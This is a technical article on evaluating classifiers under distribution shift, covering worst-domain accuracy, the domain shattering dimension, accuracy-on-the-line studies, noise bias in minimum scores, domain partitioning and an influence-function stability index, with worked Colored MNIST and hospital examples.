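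The case $K = 2$ limits ranking reversals. Suppose model A has a higher observed worst accuracy than model B but a lower OOD accuracy. The domains that cause this reversal are those where A's accuracy falls below B's OOD accuracy. B's OOD accuracy is at most B's observed worst, which is below A's, so A does worse on these domains than on any observed one. With 95% confidence, they make up at most 60% of domains when $m$ is 4 and 6% when $m$ is 59, so with many random draws only rare domains can still cause a reversal.

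Worst-domain accuracy can rank classifiers reliably with far fewer observed domains than it needs to estimate their OOD accuracy. If the agreement rates in Colored MNIST were uniform draws between 0 and 1, the colour classifier would beat the digit classifier on three observed domains only if all three rates exceeded 0.75, which happens 1.6% of the time. Across all draws, the colour classifier's worst observed accuracy would average 0.25, while its true OOD accuracy is 0.

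Training a neural network chooses among far more than 100 candidates. In the extreme case, a flexible network could learn to recognise which hospital a slide comes from and be accurate only for the hospitals in its training data. For any set of hospitals the evaluator draws, some network of this kind scores perfectly on all of them and fails everywhere else, so a bound that counts candidates is useless. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) uses a different count, relying on the fact that the solution of a convex problem depends on at most $d$ of the sampled constraints, where $d$ is the number of variables. Training a network isn't convex, so a bound for networks needs some other measure of how freely the candidates can fit one set of domains while failing on another.

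### The domain shattering dimension

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, define such a measure. In their setting the domains are independent draws from a distribution $P$, and the learner chooses from a given class of classifiers. They assume that some classifier in the class has a fairly low error in every domain, and they make no assumption about how the domains resemble each other. The goal is a classifier $\hat h$ whose error exceeds a threshold $\tau$, say 0.3, in no more than a small share $\gamma$ of domains:

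$$\Pr_{D \sim P}\big[\mathrm{err}_D(\hat h) > \tau\big] \le \gamma .$$

The learner must achieve this with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of the domains. This is a stronger goal than a low average error. Much of the theory, including *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), bounds the average error instead.

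The algorithm that Dwork, Hu and Shao analyse picks the classifier whose largest error on the observed domains is smallest, so their theorem shows when observed worst-domain accuracy works as a selection rule. They compare it with ERM in an example with two classifiers. One has an error of 0.3 in every domain, and the other has an error of 0 in half the domains and 0.5 in the rest. ERM favours the second because its average error is only 0.25, even though its worst-domain error is higher. Selection by the worst observed domain picks the second only if every observed domain comes from the half where its error is 0, which has a probability of about 6% for four draws.

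The number of domains needed depends on how independently the classifiers' successes and failures can vary across domains. Call a classifier good in a domain if its error there is below $\tau - \alpha$, for some margin $\alpha$, and bad if its error is above $\tau$. A class of classifiers shatters a set of domains if, for every subset of those domains, it contains a classifier that is good in every domain in the subset and bad in all the others. The domain shattering dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters.

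Colored MNIST provides a small example, using the domains with agreement rates of 0.1 and 0.9. With $\tau = 0.30$ and $\alpha = 0.04$, "good" means an error below 0.26.

| Classifier | Error at 0.1 | Error at 0.9 | Good in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits only | 0.25 | 0.25 | both |
| Colour only | 0.90 | 0.10 | the second |
| Colour the wrong way round | 0.10 | 0.90 | the first |
| Always answers 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | neither |

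All four patterns occur, so these classifiers shatter the pair and the dimension is at least 2. It stays at 2 even if the class also contains every neural network. Any classifier's error is a linear function of the agreement rate, because each Colored MNIST domain is a mixture of the domains with rates 0 and 1. A classifier that is good at the lowest and highest of three rates must therefore also be good at the one between them, so no class can shatter three domains.

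Let $s$ be the domain shattering dimension and $n$ the number of observed domains. Dwork, Hu and Shao prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the share of domains in which the selected classifier's error exceeds $\tau$ is at most

$$C\,\frac{s \log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

for some constant $C$. The guarantee requires a classifier in the class whose error is below $\tau$ by at least the margin in every domain, and accurate measurements of error in each observed domain.

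They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general. For some distributions of domains, the share of failures is at least of the order of $(s + \log(1/\delta))/n$, which matches the upper bound apart from the factor $\log^2 n$. The two bounds are not exactly comparable, because the lower bound uses a slightly stricter error threshold and its proof may have to add a few artificial domains to the family. So the number of domains has to grow roughly in proportion to $s$ and in inverse proportion to the share of failures one will accept.

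These bounds don't give a usable number for a benchmark, because the constant is unspecified and the researchers say the dimension is generally hard to compute. Even with $C = 1$, a dimension of 2 and $\delta = 0.05$, the upper bound exceeds 100% for four domains and is about 22% for 323. For a single model fixed in advance, the upper bound for 323 domains was 0.9%.

The domain shattering dimension is finite for any class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. A class's VC dimension, the standard measure of its flexibility, is the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Dwork, Hu and Shao show that, for a class with VC dimension $v$, the domain shattering dimension is at most of the order of $v \log(1/\alpha)$, and that some classes reach this level. But the VC dimension of a large network can run into the millions, so this bound is of little use with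 four or even 323 domains. A useful bound has to depend on the domains themselves. If $N$ reference domains are enough to approximate the errors in all the others to within $\alpha/2$, the dimension is at most $N$.

The margin $\alpha$ matters because the bound grows without limit as $\alpha$ shrinks. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, study a related problem without a margin. Their classifiers may answer with several labels, such as "cow or camel", and succeed in a domain if they include the correct label often enough for every class. Even linear classifiers of this kind can shatter any number of domains once the inputs have two or more dimensions. The number they can shatter is finite if the inputs for each label follow a Gaussian distribution that differs between domains only in position and scale. Real images need not satisfy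 this condition, so the researchers test their method on *WILDS* data instead of relying on the theorem.

### More images cannot replace more domains

Wang, Wu and Zhang prove a lower bound for average error that holds even with unlimited data from each domain. In their construction, all domains share a finite set of inputs, and one toss of a biased coin determines each input's label in each domain. More data from the same domain therefore never gives more than one toss per input, and the learner needs many domains to find out which label is more common across them. The excess error, or error above that of the best possible classifier, falls no faster than $1/E$ for $E$ training domains, and in some cases no faster than $1/\sqrt{E}$. Halving it can therefore take twice as many domains, or four times as many in those cases.

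The paper goes too far in predicting from this theorem that future algorithms will fail on benchmarks such as Colored MNIST, which has two training domains. A bound of this kind applies to the hardest distribution of domains, and a particular benchmark may be much easier. The theorem also assumes at least as many domains as the VC dimension of the class, and two is far fewer than that for any neural network.

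Their Colored MNIST experiments are more informative. They drew the rate at which colour agrees with the label uniformly between 0 and 1 for each training domain, and tested at a rate of 0.5, where colour is useless. ERM's accuracy rose from 67.0% with four training domains to 72.3% with ten and 74.4% with 192, close to the ceiling of 75%. IRM's rose from 55.0% to 72.9%. Each added domain also brought more images, but accuracy still rose with the number of domains in smaller runs where the researchers varied the number of images per domain.

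Because accuracy is linear in the agreement rate, the accuracy at 0.5 is also the average over all rates from 0 to 1. The worst-domain accuracy could have changed much more than this average. If ERM's whole shortfall from 75% came from answering by colour on some of the images, its worst accuracy would have risen from about 51% to 73%, a gain of 22 points compared with seven for the average.

The learner also needs labelled examples, and Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu reduced the number required. Let $k$ be the number of source domains and $v$ the VC dimension. Under their standard described earlier, the comparison includes only classifiers that pass an error threshold in *every* source. Meeting that standard takes about $k \times v$ labelled examples in total, apart from logarithmic terms and a factor that depends on the error levels. If the comparison also includes classifiers that fail in a share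 $\gamma$ of the sources, about $v/\gamma$ examples are enough, however many sources there are. With 1,000 hospitals as sources and $\gamma$ = 1%, the learner needs a tenth as many examples.

In the proof's hard case for the strict version, one classifier is good everywhere and each of the others fails in exactly one hospital. The learner has to examine every hospital closely, because each is the only one where some of the bad classifiers fail. The tolerant version makes the saving possible because the learner only has to reject classifiers that fail in more than 1% of hospitals, and a random selection of hospitals is enough to expose those.

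The tolerance doesn't reduce the number of source domains needed. When these are drawn at random, their number still has to grow with the domain shattering dimension, and the tolerated share $\gamma$ adds to the share of new domains in which the classifier may fail. The tolerance can reduce labelling for a consortium of 1,000 hospitals, but it can't make up for the small number of domains in a group of five.

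Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu show that, in the worst case, labelled data from the target domain reduce the number of examples a learner needs from the source domains only once there are enough target data to learn from the target alone. Testing one finished classifier takes far fewer labels. About 400 labelled images from a new hospital are enough to measure its accuracy there to within five points, with 95% confidence.

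### Benchmark domains are chosen, not sampled

Every guarantee above that depends on the number of domains assumes that the domains were drawn independently from the population in which the model will be used. Benchmarks rarely meet this condition. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches because its makers chose those four styles, and it is hard to say what population of styles a fifth would come from. Hospitals enter a dataset because they have the equipment and staff to share their data, and the rural clinics that concern Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu are missing because they lack them.

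However many domains are sampled, a bound based on them applies only to the population they came from. Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 Colored MNIST domains with agreement rates between 0.80 and 0.90. The formula then guarantees, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.3% of domains in that range are worse than the observed worst. The colour classifier still has an accuracy of 0.10 in a domain with a rate of 0.10. The gains that Wang, Wu and Zhang found likewise depended on drawing rates from the whole range. If their 192 training domains had all had rates between 0.80 and 0.90, colour would have remained the better predictor and ERM would have favoured it.

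Adding similar domains helps little, however many there are. If every classifier that matters has nearly the same error in all the domains, the domain shattering dimension is 1, and a learner gets almost everything it can from the first domain. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu use the extreme case in one of their proofs, where they copy each source several times. This increases the number of sources but leaves the problem exactly as hard.

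The count can also depend on what the researchers call a domain. The tumour dataset has five hospitals, but Tsibulsky and colleagues treat its 43 patients as the domains. For a fixed model tested on all the data, counting patients instead of hospitals would lower the 95% bound on the share of worse domains from 45% to 7%. But patients at one hospital share its scanner and staining procedure, so the 7% bound applies at best to new patients at the same five hospitals. For a claim about new hospitals, $m$ is at most 5, and it is 1 if the model trained on the other four.

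## Does the measure mislead on real benchmarks?

Nobody can count ranking reversals directly on real benchmarks, because the models' OOD accuracy is unknown. Researchers have mostly studied the related question of whether the models that perform best on data like their training data also perform best on data from elsewhere. Their answers conflict, partly because they trained different collections of models and pooled their test data differently.

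### Accuracy on the line

In 2021 Miller and colleagues compared models on pairs of test sets, one from the training distribution and one from a shifted distribution. We call a model's score on the first its familiar accuracy and its score on the second its shifted accuracy. (These papers call the second score "OOD accuracy", but we use that term for the minimum accuracy over all target domains.) They found that models with higher familiar accuracy almost always had higher shifted accuracy, and that the relationship was close to linear. This pattern is now known as "accuracy on the line".

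The line appears after a probit transform, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. It replaces an accuracy $A$ by $\Phi^{-1}(A)$, the point on a standard normal curve with a share $A$ of the area to its left. The pattern holds if, for some slope $a$ and small $\varepsilon$, every model $f$ satisfies

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{familiar}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{shifted}}(f))\right| \le \varepsilon .$$

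If $a$ is positive and two models rank in opposite orders on the two test sets, the gap between them in transformed familiar accuracy plus $a$ times the gap in transformed shifted accuracy is at most $2\varepsilon$. A close fit to the line (a small $\varepsilon$) would therefore rule out large reversals between those two test sets.

This agrees with an earlier result from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who found that carefully implemented ERM matched the best specialised methods across the DomainBed datasets. Methods designed to avoid spurious features therefore gained little over ERM, at least in average accuracy.

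### Real data with the opposite relation

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for cases where out-of-distribution accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises. Their main experiment used Camelyon17, the tumour dataset with five hospitals. They took ten networks that the dataset's makers had trained from different random seeds, froze all but the last layer of each, and retrained that layer with ten new seeds for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data). This gave 1,000 ERM models.

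They then retrained the last layer in a second way, 24 copies at a time, penalising copies for being sensitive to the same features. The resulting 24,000 models covered a much wider range of accuracies.

Among the ERM models trained from one starting network, those with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy at the unseen hospital. The differences in accuracy on familiar data were small, and some plots showed the pattern only when enlarged. The pattern was obvious among the more varied models, whose accuracy at the unseen hospital rose with accuracy on familiar data up to a point and then fell.

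Teney and colleagues also showed how earlier studies could have missed this trade-off. When they kept only the models trained for ten epochs and put all ten starting networks in one plot, the downward slopes disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar familiar accuracy and very different shifted accuracy. Discarding every model below the best familiar accuracy will produce the same band, because it removes the models that would show the trade-off.

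Four of five further datasets showed downward slopes. In one, a language model sorted abstracts of scientific papers into 172 categories, and the familiar and shifted data came from different periods. Another was Waterbirds, where the second score was worst-group accuracy.

The Camelyon17 result comes close to a ranking reversal. An evaluator may have labelled images only from the training hospitals, while the target domains also include the unseen one. If accuracy is lowest at the unseen hospital, an evaluator who chooses by familiar accuracy can select the model with the lower worst-domain accuracy. But familiar accuracy pools the training hospitals, and the lowest accuracy at any one of them might have ranked the models differently. Teney and colleagues also say it is difficult to estimate how often downward slopes occur, and their clearest evidence comes from models they trained to be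 unusually diverse.

### What a positive line can hide

A positive linear correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy across models, known as "accuracy on the line", may mean that spurious features seldom do harm, or only that the test data don't expose the harm. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show this correlation, which suggests that these datasets are unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious features.

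Colored MNIST shows how this can happen. The mixed classifiers described earlier go by the digit on a share $q$ of images and by the colour on the rest. Their familiar accuracy is $0.85 - 0.10q$ on equal amounts of data from domains with agreement rates of 0.90 and 0.80.

- In a test domain with a rate of 0.80, their accuracy is $0.80 - 0.05q$. Both scores fall as $q$ rises, so the models lie on a perfect upward line.
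- In a test domain with a rate of 0.10, their accuracy is $0.10 + 0.65q$. The same models now lie on a perfect downward line.

Over all rates from 0 to 1, the models' OOD accuracy is $0.75q$. Familiar and shifted accuracy are therefore perfectly positively correlated on the first test domain, even though that domain ranks every pair of models in the wrong order. The slope changes sign only when the test domain's rate drops below 0.75.

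So a positive line on a benchmark is weak evidence about domains that differ more than the benchmark's own. But such a benchmark is misspecified only if the evaluator needs to test for harmful shifts. A hospital whose future patients will differ only slightly from its past ones can rely on the line. Setting aside every dataset with a positive line also risks circularity, because the datasets that remain are those in which spurious features do harm, so they aren't evidence that such harm is common. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. These help with the circularity because an evaluator can identify them without first looking at how the models rank.

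### Failures inside a pooled test set

A positive correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data can also come from pooling test images on which the relation differs. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for subsets on which models with higher familiar accuracy tended to have lower shifted accuracy. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test images each one classified correctly. They then used an optimiser to choose a subset of a given size that made the correlation between the two accuracies as low as possible. They chose the subsets using some of the models and measured the correlations on others.

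For each dataset, the table gives the largest reported subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The two Camelyon17 rows use different hospitals as the test domain. CivilComments is a set of online comments that models classify as toxic or not.

| Dataset | Test examples | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
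| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the whole test set and −0.60 on the selected 77%. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets, so the smaller sample doesn't explain the change. The result also held, though more weakly, when the researchers chose the subset using some families of network architecture and checked it with others.

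These correlations don't show how much accuracy changes. Accuracy on the whole X-ray set is a weighted average of accuracy on the selected images (77%) and on the rest (23%), so its slope against familiar accuracy is the same weighted average of the two groups' slopes. The overall slope can be positive only if accuracy rises more than three times as steeply on the rest as it falls on the selected images. Models with higher familiar accuracy may therefore lose a little on most images and gain a lot on a minority.

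It is also unclear whether a domain like the selected subsets would ever occur in practice. An optimiser chose them for their negative correlation, and checking them on new models doesn't remove that selection. The X-ray subset differs from the full set in recognisable ways, including sex, race and some diagnoses, but some of the differences are modest. For example, one group of lung-lining conditions has a prevalence of 68% in the subset and 61% overall. For the ordinary photographs, descriptions generated by language models gave inconsistent results. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write in their preprint that the positive correlation "is often" an artifact of aggregation, but in the published abstract they write "can be", which fits the evidence better.

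When tested without further training, vision-language models mostly kept a strong positive correlation even on the selected images, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness, because the "familiar" images may be as new to these models as the shifted ones, or the models may have seen both in pretraining. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* also considers this kind of leak from pretraining.

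### Studies that report a worst score

Most of this evidence concerns averages over a test set, but *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* reports the lowest of three leave-one-domain-out scores. In its "Worst-Case-PACS" task, a model classifies images as showing an urban subject, such as a house, or a non-urban one, such as a giraffe. In one domain, the urban images are cartoons and the non-urban images are paintings. A second domain reverses this, and a third contains only photographs.

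On the photographs, ERM scored 97.6% and one version of TCRI, the paper's own method, scored 65.0%. ERM's lowest score across the three domains was 31.2%, and TCRI's was 62.3%. An evaluator who had only the photographs would have preferred ERM by 33 points, although its worst-domain accuracy was 31 points lower. This large reversal occurred on real images, but the task's makers had deliberately planted the spurious feature.

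Mean and minimum accuracy over the same domains can also rank methods differently. On a similar regrouping of VLCS, group DRO had the highest mean, 57.6%, but a minimum of 37.6%. The same version of TCRI had a mean of 51.9% and the highest minimum, 49.6%.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both overall and worst-group accuracy. In CelebA, a set of face photographs, sex is a spurious feature for predicting blond hair. In the CelebA setting with less spurious bias, ERM had higher overall accuracy than group DRO (0.93 against 0.92) but lower worst-group accuracy (0.89 against 0.91). These differences are only one or two times the standard deviation between training runs.

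| Study | Scores compared | Includes a worst score? |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | familiar and shifted accuracy | no |
| Teney and colleagues, Camelyon17 | pooled training hospitals and one unseen hospital | only because there is one test domain |
| Teney and colleagues, Waterbirds | familiar and worst-group accuracy | yes, over known groups |
| Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues | familiar accuracy and accuracy on part of a test set | no |
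| Zhou and colleagues | overall and worst-group accuracy | yes, over known groups |
| TCRI | mean and minimum of three held-out domains | yes, over observed domains |

The evidence so far shows that model rankings on natural data can change with the test data, but it does not show how often worst-domain accuracy selects the wrong model. None of these studies set out to compare the worst score over a few domains with the worst over a larger set that includes domains held back from the evaluator, which would measure how often rankings reverse.

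### Noise lowers the minimum

Observed worst-domain accuracy can be too high because it leaves out the worst domains, but it can also be too low because the minimum of several noisy estimates is biased downward. If a model's true accuracy is 0.80 in each of ten domains, the lowest observed accuracy will average about 0.71 with 50 test images per domain and about 0.78 with 1,000.

For $m$ domains with the same true accuracy $p$ and $n$ images each, the expected minimum is roughly

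$$p - c_m\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $c_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ independent standard normal variables. It is 1.03 for four domains, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Adding domains therefore increases the bias unless each has enough images, even though more domains give better coverage of the targets.

The bias can also distort rankings because it differs between models. Suppose model A has an accuracy of 0.80 in all ten domains, and model B has 0.82 in nine and 0.74 in the tenth. A's true worst-domain accuracy is six points higher, but with 50 images per domain, the expected observed minimum is 0.71 for both models. Any of A's ten domains can score lowest by chance, whereas B's minimum often comes from the tenth domain, where its accuracy really is lower. With 1,000 images per domain, the expected minima are about 0.78 for A and 0.74 for B.

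Noise therefore lowers measured worst-domain accuracy most for models that are equally accurate in every domain, as models that rely on an invariant feature should be. In the Colored MNIST example with rates of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the colour classifier's misleading lead over the digit classifier is five percentage points with unlimited data, but the expected lead grows to about eight with 100 images per domain.

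An evaluator can avoid the downward bias by splitting each domain's images in half, finding the lowest-scoring domain on one half and reporting that domain's accuracy on the other. For model A, the expected result is exactly 0.80. For model B, it is somewhat above 0.74, because the domain that scores lowest on the first half is sometimes not the model's worst domain.

### Cameras with very few images

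The problem is most severe in datasets with many small domains. If a model is right 80% of the time and ten cameras have one image each, there is an 89% chance that it scores zero on at least one of them. Worst-domain accuracy is then zero for almost all models, so it can't be used to rank them.

iWildCam, the wildlife dataset with 323 cameras, has very uneven numbers of images per camera. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, tested several methods on it. Their own method, LADDER, trains a separate classifier for each source domain and combines them according to how closely the style of the new camera's unlabelled images resembles each source. They left out test cameras with fewer than 50 images, which left 35, and reported the average accuracy over those instead of the minimum. The worst-camera scores, they write, remain "nearly degenerate" both before and after this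 filter.

If the filtered minimum is close to zero for every method, small samples can't be the whole explanation, and the models really do fail at some cameras, perhaps because of unfamiliar species or scenery. A model with a true accuracy of only 0.50 at each of 35 cameras, tested on 50 images from each, would have an expected minimum of about 0.35.

Replacing the minimum with an average makes the methods comparable again, but it hides these failures and no longer measures worst-domain performance. The choice of average also matters.

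| Method | Accuracy over all test images | Average over 35 cameras | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 42.3% | 33.3% | 11.2% |
| ARM-CML | 54.1% | 49.5% | 14.7% |
| LADDER | 61.7% | 50.0% | 11.6% |

LADDER leads ARM-CML, another method that adapts to each camera's unlabelled images, by almost eight points over all images and by half a point when each camera counts equally. It is behind on macro F1, which gives rare species the same weight as common ones. Filtering also removes the cameras with the fewest images, which may be harder than the others.

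The minimum was usable on FMoW, the other benchmark that Jiang and colleagues tried, which groups satellite images into a few large regions. LADDER's accuracy in the worst region was 31.5%, against 30.7% for ERM and 29.5% for ARM-CML. Over all test images, ARM-CML was 1.2 points ahead of ERM, so the mean and the minimum rank those two differently. But ERM's lead in the worst region is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the different ranking may be due to chance.

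### Domains that are hard for every model

A domain with unreliable labels can determine the worst-domain accuracy of every model. If 30% of one hospital's labels are wrong at random in a two-class problem, even a perfect tumour detector agrees with only 70% of them. The TCRI paper allows for such cases when it says to expect stable worst-domain accuracy "up to domain difficulty".

One way to allow for difficulty is to measure regret, which is a model's error in a domain minus the lowest error that any candidate model could reach there. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose choosing the model whose largest regret is smallest. In the notation used earlier, the quantity to minimise is

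$$\max_{e}\left[R_e(f) - \min_{f'} R_e(f')\right].$$

This is a form of the baseline subtraction that Arjovsky and colleagues discuss, with the best achievable error as the baseline.

Suppose the best achievable accuracy is 0.95 at a hospital with clean labels and 0.70 at one with noisy labels. Model A scores 0.80 and 0.70, and model B scores 0.94 and 0.69. Worst-domain accuracy ranks A one percentage point above B because it uses only the scores from the noisy hospital. The largest regret, meaning the largest gap between the best achievable accuracy and the model's own, is 0.15 for A and 0.01 for B. B is therefore the better choice for someone who wants a model that works well wherever good performance is possible.

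Regret is hard to measure because nobody knows the best achievable error on each domain. An evaluator can estimate it by training a separate model on each domain, but the estimate would be poor for domains with little labelled data.

Regret doesn't correct for missing domains, and it can make a ranking reversal worse. In Colored MNIST domains with rates of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, colour gives the best achievable accuracy, so the colour classifier has zero regret. The digit classifier's regret is 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Colour's lead over digits therefore grows from five points on worst accuracy to 15 on largest regret. Over all rates from 0 to 1, the largest regret is 1 for colour and 0.25 for digits, so regret ranks the two correctly only if the evaluator has suitable domains.

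A domain made up of hard examples can also produce low worst-domain accuracy without showing which models rely on spurious features. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues selected the test images that the most models misclassified, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data were almost uncorrelated, whereas the correlations on their optimised subsets were negative.

### Leave-one-domain-out scores for a different model

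Leave-one-domain-out evaluation can understate the accuracy of the final model because each test model is trained on less data. With four domains of equal size, each test model lacks a quarter of the images the final model will train on. It also lacks one of the four kinds of variation, which may matter more than the missing images.

The Colored MNIST results in the TCRI paper are an extreme case. Colour agrees with the label at rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in the three domains, and ERM's accuracy when each was held out was 71.8%, 72.8% and 10.0%. The first two models' training data included the domain with a rate of 0.1, which lowered the average rate to about 0.5, so the digit predicted the label better than colour did. The third model trained only on the domains with rates of 0.9 and 0.8, and it learned to predict the label from colour.

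The minimum of 10.0% comes from this third model, which nobody would deploy. If a final model were trained on equal amounts of data from all three domains, the average rate in its training data would be 0.60. ERM should then produce a model that relies mainly on the digit, with an accuracy of up to 75% in every domain.

The low score is still useful because it shows what ERM does when no training domain reveals that colour is an unreliable cue, but it doesn't estimate the final model's worst-domain accuracy. A score can also overestimate that accuracy, because adding an extra domain with bad labels may make the final model worse than the ones tested.

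### Where one domain ends and another begins

Even with unlimited data and a fixed model, the minimum depends on how the evaluator divides the data into domains. Consider 1,000 test images from two hospitals, each with an old and a new scanner. Model A classifies them as follows:

- hospital 1, new scanner: 368 of 400 correct (0.92)
- hospital 1, old scanner: 60 of 100 correct (0.60)
- hospital 2, new scanner: 246 of 300 correct (0.82)
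- hospital 2, old scanner: 160 of 200 correct (0.80)

Model B is right on exactly 80% of the images in each of the four groups.

| Domains | Accuracies of model A | Worst for A | Worst for B | Higher minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pool | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.80 | A |
| Two hospitals | 0.86, 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 | A |
| Two scanner types | 0.88, 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.80 | B |
| Each scanner in each hospital | 0.92, 0.60, 0.82, 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | B |

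Each model's predictions are the same in every row, yet A's minimum accuracy falls from 0.83 to 0.60 and the ranking reverses. Grouping by hospital also makes A look weakest at hospital 2, when it is least accurate on images from the old scanner at hospital 1.

Splitting a domain can never raise worst-domain accuracy, and merging domains can never lower it. A domain's accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies of its parts, so at least one part must score no higher than the whole. If an evaluator treats every image as its own domain, any model that makes even one mistake has a worst-domain accuracy of zero.

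The domains used for training can differ from those used for scoring. In the FMoW experiment, Jiang and colleagues divided the training images by year, then reported accuracy for the worst region. Worst-domain accuracies from two papers that use the same images are therefore comparable only if both papers divide the images into the same domains for scoring.

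## Can stability across domains reveal what accuracy hides?

Worst-domain accuracy leaves out how much a model's accuracy varies between the observed domains. Stability measures are designed to use such information, on the reasoning that a model that treats all the observed domains alike has probably not learned features whose relation to the label changes between them. Ye and colleagues proposed one in the paper where they demonstrated the ranking reversals, and another in their later framework paper.

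### An index from the influence function

The influence function, a tool from robust statistics, estimates without retraining how far a fitted model's parameters would move if some of the data counted slightly more. Statisticians usually apply it to single data points, but Ye and colleagues apply it to whole domains, in five steps.

1. Split the trained network into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a top layer, which turns those numbers into a prediction. Keep the feature extractor fixed.
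2. Give one domain $e$ a small extra weight $\delta$ in the training loss.
3. Calculate how fast the top layer's parameters $\gamma$ would move as $\delta$ grows from zero:

$$M_e = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\gamma\, \ell_e .$$

4. Do this for every observed domain and compute the covariance matrix of the moves. Its largest eigenvalue is the variance of the moves along the direction in which they differ most.
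5. Take the natural logarithm of that eigenvalue:

$$\mathcal{V} = \ln \lambda_{\max}\big(\mathrm{Cov}_e(M_e)\big).$$

In the third step, $\nabla_\gamma\,\ell_e$ is the gradient of the domain's average loss, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training objective, which measures how sharply the objective curves in each direction. The index is low when extra weight on any domain would move the top layer in nearly the same way, and high when a feature is more useful in some domains than in others.

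The feature extractor stays fixed for two reasons. First, if it could also change, the top layer's weight on a feature might grow while the extractor shrank the feature by more, and the change in weight would then misrepresent how much the model uses that feature. Second, ordinary training rarely reaches an exact minimum, and the eigenvalues of a whole network's Hessian differ so much in size that computing its inverse is slow and inaccurate. Restricting the calculation to the top layer made it up to 2,000 times faster.

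The raw index has no fixed reference point because it depends on the scale of the network's features. Doubling every feature and halving the top layer's weights leaves the predictions unchanged, but those weights then move half as far, so the index can fall by up to 2 ln 2, or about 1.4. Ye and colleagues therefore compute a baseline for each model. They pool the observed data, split it randomly into the same number of artificial domains, and recalculate the index. If the original index is much higher than this baseline, the model uses features that vary across the observed domains.

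They don't say how far above the baseline the index has to be, which depends on the amount of data. The artificial domains differ only by sampling noise, so ten times as many images per domain lower the baseline by about ln 10, or 2.3, but hardly change the index of a model that uses a varying feature. With enough data, even a harmless difference between domains will put the index well above the baseline.

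The index is meant to supplement accuracy, so a low value counts as evidence of good OOD accuracy only if the model is already accurate on the observed domains. The advice is to try a method such as IRM if an ERM model's index is well above the baseline. If the two values are close, it is to keep ERM and look for more varied domains if its OOD accuracy has to improve.

### A regression solved by hand

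Ye and colleagues test the idea on a regression with two inputs, an invariant feature X₁ and a spurious feature X₂. Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance 1, and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance $s$. Only $s$ and the distribution of X₁ can differ between domains.

Take two training domains with $s = 1$ and $s = 3$ and unlimited data from each. ERM gives X₁ a weight of 2/3 and X₂ a weight of 1/3. The second weight cancels a third of the noise in Y but adds a third of the noise in X₂, so the mean squared error in a domain is

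$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 s = \frac{4+s}{9}.$$

This comes to 0.56 in one observed domain and 0.78 in the other. The invariant model, which gives X₁ a weight of 1 and ignores X₂, has an error of 1 in every domain. An evaluator who compares the worst observed errors will therefore choose ERM, since 0.78 is less than 1. But ERM has the larger error in any domain where $s$ exceeds 5, and at $s = 50$ its error is 6.

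Extra weight $\delta$ on the domain with $s = 1$ would raise ERM's weight on X₂ by $\delta/9$ and lower its weight on X₁ by the same amount, because X₂ is more reliable there. Extra weight on the other domain would do the opposite. The largest eigenvalue of the covariance is 2/81, and the index is ln(2/81), or about −3.7. For training domains with noise variances $s_1$ and $s_2$, the general formula is

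$$\mathcal{V}_{\text{ERM}} = 2\ln\frac{2\sqrt{2}\,|s_1 - s_2|}{(s_1+s_2+2)^2}.$$

Putting extra weight on either domain would also move some of the invariant model's weight onto X₂, but by the same amount in both cases. The moves therefore have no variance, so the logarithm tends to minus infinity. As a result, the index is better for the model that is safer when $s$ can be large, whereas the worst observed error is better for the other model.

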